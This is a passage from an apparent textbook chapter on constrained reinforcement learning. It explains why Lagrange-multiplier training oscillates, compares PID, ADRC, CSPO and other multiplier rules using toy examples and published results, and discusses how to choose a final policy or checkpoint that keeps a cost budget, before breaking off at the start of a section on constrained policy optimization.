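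Cost reaches the budget of 25 at iteration 3, but λ stays at zero until cost exceeds the budget. Cost peaks at 40 in iteration 7 and then falls, but λ more than doubles over the next three iterations because cost is still above the budget and every overrun adds to λ. When λ peaks at about 3.2 in iteration 10, cost is already below the budget. λ is now three times the value needed to hold cost steady, so cost falls almost to zero. λ then drops to zero as well, and at iteration 16 both return to their starting values and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

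λ lags behind cost because it is a running total of past differences between cost and budget. It rises whenever cost is over budget, even if cost is falling fast, so it peaks only when cost falls back to the budget. If cost oscillates in a regular wave, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does. Stooke and colleagues saw this delay in a training run with Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints.

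Changing the step size alters the swings but does not remove them. At K = 0.005, a tenth of the original value, cost climbs to 60.8 and stays over budget for 20 iterations. At K = 0.5, cost peaks at 35 but averages only 16.8 over a cycle, and λ jumps between 0 and 8.75. The agent then leaves a third of its budget unused because it spends much of its training recovering from excessive penalties.

Changing λ slowly has a theoretical justification, because convergence proofs for the method generally assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is nearly optimal for each value of λ before λ changes again. But Stooke and colleagues point out that, in practice, the agent may then go through many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect.

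### The equation of a damped spring

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained these swings in the 1980s with an analogy from mechanics. They studied how to minimise a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. When an agent is trained, x is the weights of the policy network, f is minus the return, and g is the overrun J_C − d.

If training runs in very small steps, x and λ change continuously:

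ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = K·g

A dot marks a rate of change, and ∇f and ∇g are the directions in which f and g increase fastest. Taking the rate of change of the first equation, and replacing λ̇ with K·g, gives

ẍ + Aẋ + K·g(x)∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the policy back towards the budget in proportion to the overrun. The middle term is friction, and its strength A depends on the curvature of the return and the cost as functions of the policy's weights. A larger K makes the spring stiffer, so the policy oscillates faster.

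Platt and Barr proved that the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint if there is friction in every direction and x stays within bounds. Such friction is not guaranteed in a neural network. The toy model never settles because its formula for cost has no curvature, which leaves it without friction.

Platt and Barr saw the same behaviour in a decoding problem with a linear objective, where the basic method produced oscillations that did not die down. They fixed this by adding a quadratic penalty, (c/2)g², to the objective. Any c between 0.02 and 2.0 damped the oscillations. The penalty is zero when the constraint holds, so it does not change the solution.

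### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues left the objective alone and changed the formula for λ. Engineers have long used *PID controllers* to keep a measured quantity, such as the temperature of an oven, at a set value. The initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative, which refer to the present error, the sum of past errors and the current trend. The ordinary multiplier update is a controller with the integral term alone. The full version is

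λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_prev))

where J_prev is the cost in an earlier iteration and I is the running total of overruns, which can't go below zero.

The *proportional term* responds to the current overrun and disappears when the overrun does. In the toy model, λ becomes the same running total as before plus 0.1(J − 25). Cost then peaks at 32.5 instead of 40, drops to 21.8, rises to 26.3 and gradually settles at 25. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to A, and this addition acts as friction against any movement that changes the cost. It can never reduce the friction, whereas Platt and Barr's penalty also adds a curvature term that might.

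The *integral term* is still necessary, because the proportional term is zero when cost equals the budget. The toy agent's cost holds steady only when λ is 1. With the proportional term alone, λ is 1 only when cost is 35, so the agent would settle 10 units over budget.

The *derivative term* can respond to rising cost before cost reaches the budget. If the toy model's λ also includes 0.1 times the latest rise in cost, λ is already 0.5 when cost first reaches 25, and peak cost falls to 30.6. The formula ignores falls in cost, so this term does not slow a recovery.

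| Rule in the toy model | Peak cost | Peak λ | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, K = 0.005 | 60.8 | 2.3 | Long swings |
| Running total, K = 0.05 | 40 | 3.2 | Repeats every 16 iterations |
| Running total, K = 0.5 | 35 | 8.8 | Repeats every 10 iterations |
| K = 0.05, plus proportional term | 32.5 | 1.6 | Settles at 25 |
| K = 0.05, plus proportional and derivative terms | 30.6 | 1.4 | Settles at 25 |

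### The original PID experiments

Stooke and colleagues added their controller to PPO and tested it on Safety Gym tasks with three robots, Point, Car and Doggo. With the ordinary update, they saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most environments. To compare update rules by the harm done while the agent is learning, they added up the amount by which average cost exceeded the budget in each training iteration.

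On DoggoGoal2, with a budget of 50, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Larger values made the oscillations smaller and faster until they vanished, but also lowered the return. With a proportional term of 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation disappeared for any K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1. The proportional term also reduced the total overrun in all four environments they examined this way, again for K_I below 0.1. Adding it therefore widens the range of workable settings for K_I.

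A further experiment examined why a fast multiplier lowers return, using the Doggo robot on a button-pressing task. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, cost stayed close to the budget of 200, but the weight on cost, u, jumped between its extremes, so the agent learned only to avoid cost in some iterations and only to earn reward in others. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u was fairly steady, so the agent could learn about reward in every iteration, and its return was higher.

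The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the same task. In another test, the researchers raised the budget partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on a task with the Car robot. With the derivative term, cost climbed towards the new budget more gradually and overshot it less. A slower rise gives people monitoring a system more time to intervene.

These results are strong evidence that the ordinary update oscillates and that a proportional term damps the oscillation. They provide less evidence about how much the choice of update rule affects the finished agent. The researchers also tuned their controllers by hand.

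### A less favourable comparison

Spoor and colleagues compared the rules on that second point. The March 2026 version of their study covers 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used fixed multipliers to trace the return-cost frontiers, and also trained agents with the ordinary update, which they call gradient ascent, and with a PID rule. Each task had two budgets, and each combination had ten runs. They recorded return and cost over the last 5% of training.

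No rule was best throughout, and often the better rule on a task depended on the budget. Counting across their 16 combinations of task and budget, average cost ended above the budget in four cases with gradient ascent and in seven with PID. Most of these overruns were small, but a few were not:

| Task and budget | Gradient ascent: return, cost | PID: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
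| PointGoal1, 25 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| PointPush1, 25 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 |
| Hopper velocity, 25 | 1,683, 24.5 | 1,444, 26.6 |
| Ant velocity, 25 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |

On PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, the PID agents got their higher return by incurring nearly three times the allowed cost, so it doesn't count in their favor. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, PID had both the higher return and the lower cost.

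This comparison put PID control at a disadvantage. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, while gradient ascent used a step size of 0.035, 350 times K_I. By the published formulas, an overrun of 17.5 raises λ by about 0.6 in one update of gradient ascent. Under PID, the same overrun in all 1,750 updates of a run would raise λ by only about 3, an increase that gradient ascent would produce in five updates. The large overrun on PointGoal1 therefore seems to come from gains that made the multiplier move too slowly, rather than from PID control itself. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common in practice and list testing only one as a limitation.

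Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested the same two rules on PointGoal with a budget of 25. Their gradient-ascent agents had a return of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, close to Spoor and colleagues' result. But their PID agents, at a cost of 25.1, had a return of only 6.4, about a quarter of the 24.7 that Spoor and colleagues found. The gap between the two PID results suggests that the details of the set-up matter more than the choice between the two rules.

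The two sides also measured different things, with Stooke and colleagues counting overruns throughout training and Spoor and colleagues looking at the results at the end. A designer who trains in a simulator, where overruns do no harm, has little reason to prefer PID if gradient ascent brings the cost to the budget by the end of training. For a robot that learns in a real warehouse, every overrun during training matters, so the case for a proportional term is much stronger.

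### Controllers from 2026

Several newer methods try to make the multiplier respond sooner or to reduce the tuning that PID needs. One of them, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from engineering.

The first is a moving target. If the agent's cost starts far above the budget, a controller that aims straight for the budget makes abrupt changes to λ. Zhang and colleagues instead let the target slide from the starting cost J_0 to d. If the cost is initially flat, the target after t iterations is

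r(t) = d + (J_0 − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With a starting cost of 60, a budget of 25 and c = 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 iterations and 32 after 30. The controller thus tolerates costs above the budget early on, which makes sense only where early overruns are acceptable.

The second change is an *observer*, a running estimate of how much of the trend in cost is due to something other than λ, such as the agent's discovery of a faster but more dangerous route. The controller corrects for this estimate directly, without waiting for overruns to build up. The full formula for λ has the same three terms as PID, with errors measured from the moving target, plus a small correction for the target's acceleration. The main new elements are the target and a procedure that sets the observer's speed from the costs seen so far.

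On RacecarGoal, a navigation task with a simulated racing car, PPO agents were over budget for 81% of training with the ordinary update, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. Their average costs over training were 54, 49 and 30. The differences were much smaller with TD3, a method that learns from stored experience, where agents were over budget for 75%, 73% and 71% of training. PID beat the ordinary update in seven of the eight comparisons of this kind, in line with Stooke and colleagues' findings about behaviour during training.

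Zhang and colleagues also removed each part in turn from the PPO version on this task. The complete method was over budget for 33% of training. The share rose to 65% without the moving target and to 54% without the observer's gain, compared with 79% for PID. They describe the method as robust to its settings, but raising the weight on the current error from 0.01 to 1 increased the share from 20% to 70%. Every setting they tested still did better than PID.

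Belouadah and colleagues' own method, *CSPO* (constraint-sensitive policy optimization), keeps the ordinary update and adds a correction that applies only while the agent is over budget. The size of the correction depends on how steeply cost changes with the network's weights. Let g be the overrun and s the steepness, the amount by which cost changes per unit of movement in the steepest direction. The shortest way back to the budget then has length g/s, and CSPO uses the multiplier

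λ + α·g/s²

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the overrun to remove in one step. Suppose g is 10 and α is 0.3. If s is 5, the correction is 0.12, and if s is 20, it is only 0.0075. In both cases, a step of unit size removes about 3 units of cost. A fixed proportional term would be too weak where cost is flat and too strong where it is steep. Since the correction vanishes once the policy is within budget, it does not change which policy is optimal.

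Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, each with a budget of 25. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that stayed within budget. On PointGoal, its return was 23.8 at a cost of 23.7. It did worse on the velocity task for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Its return there was about 2,000, compared with 2,800 for PID, which also stayed within budget. CSPO's average cost on that task was 15.5, so it left more than a third of the budget unused.

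CSPO is deliberately cautious where cost changes steeply. After an overrun, the simulated humanoid took an average of 2.3 training rounds to get back within budget in flat regions and 6.2 in steep ones. The method depends on good estimates of the steepness, which are hard to get when costs are rare or jump suddenly. Belouadah and colleagues used an α of 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, where they expect overruns to be larger and more sudden. For designers who can't predict the size and suddenness of overruns, they suggest setting α to the overrun divided by the budget, capped at 1.

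A single multiplier for all states is optimal under a total budget, but a per-step limit gives each state its own constraint and so requires *state-dependent multipliers*. Researchers train a second neural network to output λ for any given state, which makes oscillation worse. As *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains, raising λ at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby, because the network gives similar states similar multipliers. When the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the network gets less training data from there and may stop assigning it a high λ.

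The remedy in that paper has two parts. A quadratic penalty like Platt and Barr's responds at once to an unsafe state, before the multiplier has caught up. And the program no longer nudges the network's weights in the direction of the violation. It first calculates what the multiplier in each sampled state should be,

target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) is the expected future cost from state x and ρ is the strength of the penalty, and then trains the network to match those targets. It does this only once every 200 policy updates, so that the policy has time to adapt.

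Across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each, this method had the best combined results on return and cost, and its training curves were much steadier than those of an ordinary multiplier network. Keeping the penalty but returning to small adjustments of the weights increased the oscillations. The convergence proof assumes that return and cost have a particular curvature as the policy changes, which may not hold for neural-network policies.

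The trained multiplier network can also serve as a map of risk. As the robot's speed increased, the multipliers rose around the obstacles, where the robot would need more room to brake, and fell inside them, because a fast robot leaves sooner. The ordinary multiplier network marked almost the whole floor as dangerous at high speed.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the quadratic penalty. Its policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it over several steps. The Lagrangian guides each refinement, so a swing in λ distorts every action the agent takes. Cheng and colleagues trace much of the instability to the start of training, when cost estimates are poor and λ responds to their errors. No formula for λ can correct errors in the measured cost. The penalty limits the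 instability by adding curvature near the budget, and this curvature term has the same mathematical form as the friction in the spring equation.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the running total with a small optimisation problem, solved on a frozen batch of recorded experience, to find the λ that suits the current policy. PPO or another algorithm still updates the policy. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents two refinements alongside the ordinary update, PID and ADRC.

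### Choosing the settings

Because λ* scales with the units of reward, the right step size does too. With rewards ten times as large, a multiplier with the same K takes about ten times as long to reach λ*. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost part of the policy update by

β = (size of the reward gradient) / (size of the cost gradient)

where a gradient is the change to the network's weights that would raise return, or cost, fastest. Reward and cost then have equal influence at λ = 1, whatever their units. On PointGoal1, they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the correction, training went very differently in the three cases, and with it the curves were nearly identical. The correction also makes 1 a natural starting value for λ, which Spoor and colleagues used.

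Noise in the cost estimates limits how strongly λ can react to them. Suppose single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 and each batch contains 20 episodes. The estimate of J_C then has a standard error of 30/√20, or about 6.7. With K_P = 0.1, chance alone would typically move λ by 0.67 between iterations. Noise affects the derivative term even more, because that term depends on the difference between two noisy estimates. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed both terms. Their proportional term weighted each new measurement at 5% and the previous average at 95%, and their derivative term compared costs 15 iterations apart. Heavier smoothing makes λ steadier but brings back some of the delay that these terms are meant to remove. Larger batches reduce noise without adding this delay, but they require more simulation.

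It is reasonable to correct for the scale of the rewards first, then find a K_I that brings cost to the budget within the planned training time, and then raise K_P until the oscillations die down. The derivative term is worth adding only if overshoot during training does real harm. Stooke and colleagues' results suggest that the exact value of K_I matters much less once K_P is high enough.

The designer may also want to train with a budget slightly below the real one. In Spoor and colleagues' runs on PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, gradient ascent had an average cost of 9.1, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.5. A run one standard deviation above the average would cost about 11.5, which is over the budget. They raise the question of a stricter training budget but do not test one. A stricter budget would lower the return, and by a lot on tasks where the frontier is steep.

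### Reading the training curves

Plotting average cost, the budget, λ and the return over the course of training is enough to identify most faults.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises and falls in waves, and λ peaks after cost does | λ depends only on the running total | Add or raise K_P |
| Cost is still over budget at the end, and λ is still climbing | K_I is too small for the scale of the rewards | Raise K_I, rescale, or train for longer |
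| λ jumps between zero and high values, and the return is low | K_I is too large, or the cost estimate is noisy | Lower K_I, smooth, or use larger batches |
| Cost levels off above the budget, and λ is constant | There is no integral term, or λ has reached its upper limit | Restore the term or raise the limit |
| Cost stays far below the budget while λ slowly falls | λ is left over from an earlier overrun, or started too high | Train for longer, or lower the starting value |
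| λ is zero throughout, and cost is within budget | The budget is slack | Lower the budget if the extra cost matters |
| λ keeps growing, and cost no longer falls | The budget may be impossible to meet | Measure the lowest achievable cost |

The cost at a single iteration can be misleading. In the toy run, the cost at iteration 10 is 22.7, within the budget of 25, but it is 31.9 one iteration earlier and 11.9 one iteration later. The average over the whole cycle is 20.3, also within budget, even though six of the 16 policies in the cycle exceed the budget. The next section covers how to choose which policy to keep from a run like this.

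A λ that keeps growing is the hardest sign to interpret. Platt and Barr noted that multipliers grow without limit when two constraints contradict each other, and the same happens with a single budget that no policy can meet. But λ also climbs for a long time when the budget is achievable and the agent is slow to learn to avoid hazards. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can train a separate agent to minimise cost and ignore reward. If that agent gets well below the budget, the budget is feasible and the problem is in the training. If it can't, more training under the multiplier is unlikely to help, and the designer has to raise the budget or change the task.

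## Getting a final policy that keeps the budget

Training with a Lagrange multiplier produces a new policy at every iteration, and engineers usually deploy the last one. Many proofs that this training works concern the average of these policies. The last policy can be far over budget even when the average meets the budget exactly.

### How overruns cancel out

Suppose training with a budget of 25 alternates between two policies, with costs of 0 and 50. After 1,000 iterations, the average cost is 25, but 500 of the policies exceed the budget. Whether the last policy is one of them depends only on when training stops.

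Researchers use two totals to describe such a run. With π_k for the policy at iteration k, they are

weak violation = Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

strong violation = Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

"Violation" in these names means a policy's budget overrun, not a single step that incurs cost. In the alternating run, each overrun of 25 cancels an underspend of 25, so the weak violation is 0. The strong violation includes only the overruns, so it is 500 × 25 = 12,500.

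Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain why the difference between strong and weak violation matters. If the strong violation over 10,000 policies is 100, at most 100 of them can be over budget by 1 or more, but a small weak violation sets no such limit.

Training has *average-iterate convergence* if the average of its policies approaches an optimal policy, and *last-iterate convergence* if the current policy does. The average can be used as a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing every policy from training, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice.

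Averaging the weights of the stored networks does not produce the mixture policy, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. On a problem with two states, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the average over policies converged when the policy was a table of probabilities, but averaging a network's weights failed.

They also show that a published training curve can easily hide the problem. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The curves looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

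### What the duality result leaves open

The multiplier method relies on strong duality, which means that the Lagrangian's maximum at λ* equals the best return within the budget. The linear-programming proof covers only finitely many states and actions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy's cost is strictly below the budget (*Slater's condition*). The proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. The return-cost frontier is therefore concave, as in the finite case, and strong duality holds.

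For neural networks, the result holds approximately. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the gap is then at most

(1 + λ) · ε / (1 − γ)

where λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With λ = 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.3, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

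The designer needs a policy, but the theorem only shows that two numbers are equal. Paternain and colleagues also prove that updating λ brings the maximum of the Lagrangian close to the best return, but this doesn't bound the cost of the policy at the last iteration. The proof assumes that for every λ the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, which is hard to check for a large network. They concede that the usual policy networks don't meet the approximation condition, because these output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't represent a robot that swerves left around a hazard half the time and right the other half, because the mean of those two actions would take the robot straight into the hazard.

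### A problem that no fixed weighting solves

The monitoring problem from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues shows that the optimal multipliers can reveal little about the optimal policy. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It cannot stay at the base, but from a region it can either stay or return to base. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region, so each region's multiplier adds reward for time spent there instead of subtracting it. A step at base gives a reward of 1, and a step in region 1 or 2 gives λ₁ or λ₂.

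| Multipliers | Best policy for that weighting | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to base at every opportunity | Only half the time is left for the two regions, which need two-thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in region 1 | No time in region 2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in region 2 | No time in region 1 |
| Both exactly 1 | Any policy | The weighting doesn't favour the right one |

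When both multipliers are 1, every step earns the same amount wherever the agent is. The optimal policy, which tosses a fair coin in all three places, therefore scores no better than a policy that stays in one region forever.

A training program that adjusts the multipliers therefore keeps switching the agent between regions. The multiplier for a neglected region rises until it passes 1, the agent moves there and stays, and the multiplier falls again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run behaviour still satisfies the constraints with probability 1, and that its average reward is below the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. This guarantee holds only while the multipliers keep changing. If an engineer stops the updates and deploys the current policy, it will fail in one of the ways listed in the table.

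### Making the multiplier part of the state

One remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after deployment. During training, the policy receives the multipliers as an extra input, and the program varies them so that the agent learns the best behaviour for each setting. Any ordinary learning algorithm can do this. Once the agent is deployed, the network stays fixed, but a simple rule adjusts the multipliers according to the agent's recent behaviour.

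In the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues updated the multipliers every 10 steps with a step size of 0.5. Ten steps outside region 1 raise λ₁ by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and ten steps inside it lower λ₁ by about 0.33. These changes cancel when the agent spends one period inside for every two outside, which is the required third of its time. The multiplier therefore records how far the agent has fallen behind that requirement.

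With five shortcuts and an average budget of 8, the same method would make the robot take C in every second episode, as the optimal policy requires. When λ is just below 2, the robot takes A, B and C at a total cost of 11, which pushes λ above 2. In the next episode it skips C, which lowers the cost to 5 and brings λ back below 2.

Ordinary multiplier training also satisfies the constraints over time if training never stops. It reacts more slowly than a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, which can switch at once, because the network has to relearn its behaviour each time the multiplier changes. In one such run on the monitoring problem, a multiplier passed 1 at about iteration 382,000, and the policy switched at about iteration 390,000.

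*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) scaled the idea to 1,000 agents that manage electricity demand under a shared limit on grid capacity. Each agent exchanges its multiplier with its neighbours, so that all of them use roughly the same value. Without this exchange, the agents stayed within the limit only by postponing demand forever.

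The method requires a deployed agent that can measure its own cost, and it controls only long-run averages. Knowing the multiplier only makes the agent compensate after it overspends, whereas knowing its remaining budget can stop it from overspending in the current episode.

### Steadying the last policy

Other methods try to make training settle, so that the last policy can be deployed unchanged. ReLOAD, from Moskovitz and colleagues, uses *optimistic* updates, which replace the latest measurement with a forecast. If the average cost has risen from 30 to 35, the multiplier's update uses 2 × 35 − 30 = 40, as if the rise were going to continue:

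λ′ = max(0, λ + K(2J_C − J_prev − d))

The policy update does the same with its estimates of how good each action is, so the program has to keep a copy of the previous value network.

In the toy model from the previous section, the ordinary rule made cost swing between 0 and 40 indefinitely. With forecasts in both updates, cost peaks at 32.5, dips to 21.9 and settles at 25. With a forecast only in the multiplier's update, it keeps cycling, with peaks of about 35. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that this can happen in general: there are problems on which training doesn't settle unless both updates are optimistic. (A proportional term strong enough to settle the toy model also changes only the multiplier's rule, so the theorem doesn't mean that such changes never help.)

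ReLOAD also scored best on five simulated control tasks that Moskovitz and colleagues chose because standard agents oscillate on them. The score was return minus a penalty for overruns. ReLOAD beat both PID control and agents trained with the multiplier fixed at its average from earlier runs. Its walker met the height limit by learning to move forward on its knees. But the convergence proof covers only a version that works directly with occupancy measures, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for neural networks.

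A second approach, *entropy regularisation*, gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. This removes ties, because each multiplier then has exactly one best policy, and the cost of that policy changes smoothly with the multiplier. Take the five shortcuts again, with a bonus of weight 1. The robot takes a shortcut with reward r and cost c with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r − λc))

With the bonus, the policy at λ = 1.99 takes C in 51% of episodes, with an average cost of 8 and a return of 24.8, compared with an optimum of 25. At λ = 2.1, its average cost is 7.0, whereas without the bonus it would be 5. In the monitoring problem, all policies tie on reward when both multipliers are 1, so the bonus selects the most random one, which tosses a fair coin everywhere. This policy is optimal.

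Lu and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for a method of this kind that makes one policy update per multiplier update. Under their bound, halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. An earlier bound, for episodes of fixed length, implied about 1,000 times as many. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds exploration so that the agent can learn an unknown environment from experience. For problems small enough to store in a table, its bound implies that halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes, down from about 16,000 times.

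### Limiting overruns during learning

If the agent learns in the real world, the policies it uses during training matter as much as the final one. Müller and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, as Platt and Barr did, and prove that strong violation over K episodes then grows only in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The agent must first gather data using a policy already known to be safe. For a racing car, that policy could be to drive very slowly and stay well inside the track.

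*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, a method that combines regularisation with a safety margin. The agent trains against a stricter budget at first, and the margin shrinks as the agent's estimates improve. Because the margin shrinks no faster than the errors it must cover, later policies stay within the true budget, and the strong violation hardly grows with the number of episodes. The drawback is slower progress on reward. Over a million episodes, the bound on lost return is on the order of 100,000, compared with 1,000 for the best methods without a last-iterate guarantee.

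"Near-constant" can still be a very large number. The proof allows overruns throughout an initial phase, and the bound on that phase's length grows at least with the ninth power of the episode length. The ninth power is about 2 million for 5-step episodes and 10^27 for 1,000-step episodes. Zuo and colleagues ran experiments on problems with 20 states and 5-step episodes, and multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too cautious. FlexDOME's overruns stayed close to zero, but the margin was so much smaller than the theoretical value that the experiments don't test the schedule the proof requires.

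Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, go further and guarantee, with high probability, that the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the budget. This is what "episode-wise" means in the title, so a single episode's actual cost can still exceed the budget by chance. Their agent assumes the worst about uncertain costs and the best about uncertain rewards. It falls back on a known safe policy whenever it has too little data about that policy's cost, which happens in only a small number of episodes.

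Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, drop the running total that causes the cancellation. Before each episode, their program chooses one of several ready-made controllers. It sets the weight on cost from its current estimates alone, so past underspending does not lower the weight. The weight is zero if the estimated cost is within budget, and otherwise just high enough to bring that cost down to the budget. If no single weight gives exactly the budgeted cost, the program randomises between the choices on either side of that cost.

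They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with six controllers and a budget of 1.75 cm average overshoot above the target height, and on a simulated building with eight thermostat schedules. Strong violation was six to nine times lower than with two methods that accumulate past overruns. On the quadrotor, the weight took about 10,000 episodes to settle with those methods and fewer than 1,000 with the new one.

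| Method | What the proof covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLOAD (Moskovitz and colleagues) | Last policy | Full knowledge of a problem with finitely many states |
| Lu and colleagues | Last policy | Finitely many states, or a log-linear policy with good features |
| Tran and colleagues | Last policy, with exploration | A log-linear policy, values that fit a known class of functions, Slater's condition |
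| Müller and colleagues | Strong violation | Finitely many states, a known safe policy and its distance from the budget |
| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | Strong violation and last policy | Finitely many states, Slater's condition |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Every policy | Dynamics linear in known features, a known safe policy, a single budget |
| Pandit and colleagues | Strong violation | A fixed list of controllers, costs that fit a known class of functions, a known safety margin |

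A log-linear policy scores each action with a weighted sum of fixed features. None of these proofs covers a policy that learns its features during training, as a deep network does. The controller-selection result comes closest because it allows any kind of controller, including a neural network. But it treats each episode as a separate choice, and Pandit and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work. For a robot with a deep policy network, the evidence for optimism or regularisation therefore comes from experiments.

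### Choosing a checkpoint

Engineers who train deep networks have to find a safe policy by testing. They can save the network at regular intervals, run each saved copy (a *checkpoint*) on fresh episodes, discard the checkpoints that are not clearly within budget, and keep the remaining one with the highest return.

Two policies can stay within the budget for different reasons. In the toy run with the ordinary rule, the policies at iterations 2 and 10 have costs of 20 and 22.7, both under the budget of 25. At iteration 2, λ is still zero, so the agent has had no reason to avoid hazards, and its cost is low only because it hasn't yet found the faster, more dangerous routes. By iteration 10, it has been under a heavy penalty for several iterations. Comparing the policies' returns will show which one makes better use of its budget.

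A checkpoint's measured average cost has to be far enough below the budget to allow for chance. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 3. To be 95% confident that the checkpoint's true cost is at most 25, the engineer needs a measured average of about 20 or less over 100 episodes, or about 23.4 or less over 1,000.

Testing many checkpoints makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true cost of 27. After 100 episodes each, at least one will almost certainly have a measured average below 25, and there is a 19% chance that at least one passes the stricter threshold of 20. The engineer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes and report only the second result.

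### When to keep a mixture

Sometimes no single checkpoint has a cost just under the budget. Suppose the best checkpoint within a budget of 25 has a cost of 12 and a return of 15, and the next has a cost of 37 and a return of 27. Using each in half of all episodes gives an average cost of 24.5 and an average return of 21. One budget needs at most two policies, so there is no need to store every checkpoint from the training run.

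Choosing a policy by coin toss is acceptable only if the designer cares about the average cost and the system chooses again for every episode. If each robot in a fleet of 100 chose only once, about 50 would have an average cost of 37 throughout their service. Alternating on a fixed schedule avoids long runs of the higher-cost policy. If the operator knows something about each episode in advance, such as the payload or the weather, a selector like that of Pandit and colleagues can replace the coin toss and use the higher-cost policy where it brings the most extra return for its cost.

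## Training with constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts a new policy's cost before the agent adopts it and considers only policies whose predicted cost is within the budget. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises only after the agent's measured cost has exceeded the budget. How well CPO works depends on the accuracy of its predictions. If they were perfect, every policy in the training run would meet the budget, not just the last one.

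### One update

Each iteration of CPO has three steps:

1. Run the current policy π for a batch of episodes, and estimate its average cost and its reward and cost advantages.
2. Among the policies close to π, find the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is at most d.
3. If every policy close to π has a predicted cost above d, ignore reward and take the step that reduces cost the most.

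The predictions rest on the identity given earlier, which adds up the old policy's cost advantages along the path of a new policy π′. The program has no data from the new path, so it uses the states that the old policy visited:

predicted J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C^π(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here s is a state from the old policy's episodes, with later visits discounted, and a is an action that the new policy would take there. The return has an equivalent formula. At the hazard where crossing had a cost advantage of +3 and going around had −3, a policy that crosses 57% of the time instead of 50% has an average cost advantage of 0.57 × 3 − 0.43 × 3 = 0.42. A robot that crosses more often also ends up in different places afterwards, where its behaviour has changed too, and the formula leaves out this effect.

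The prediction is good only for small changes, so CPO limits how far the policy can move. It measures the change in each state by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

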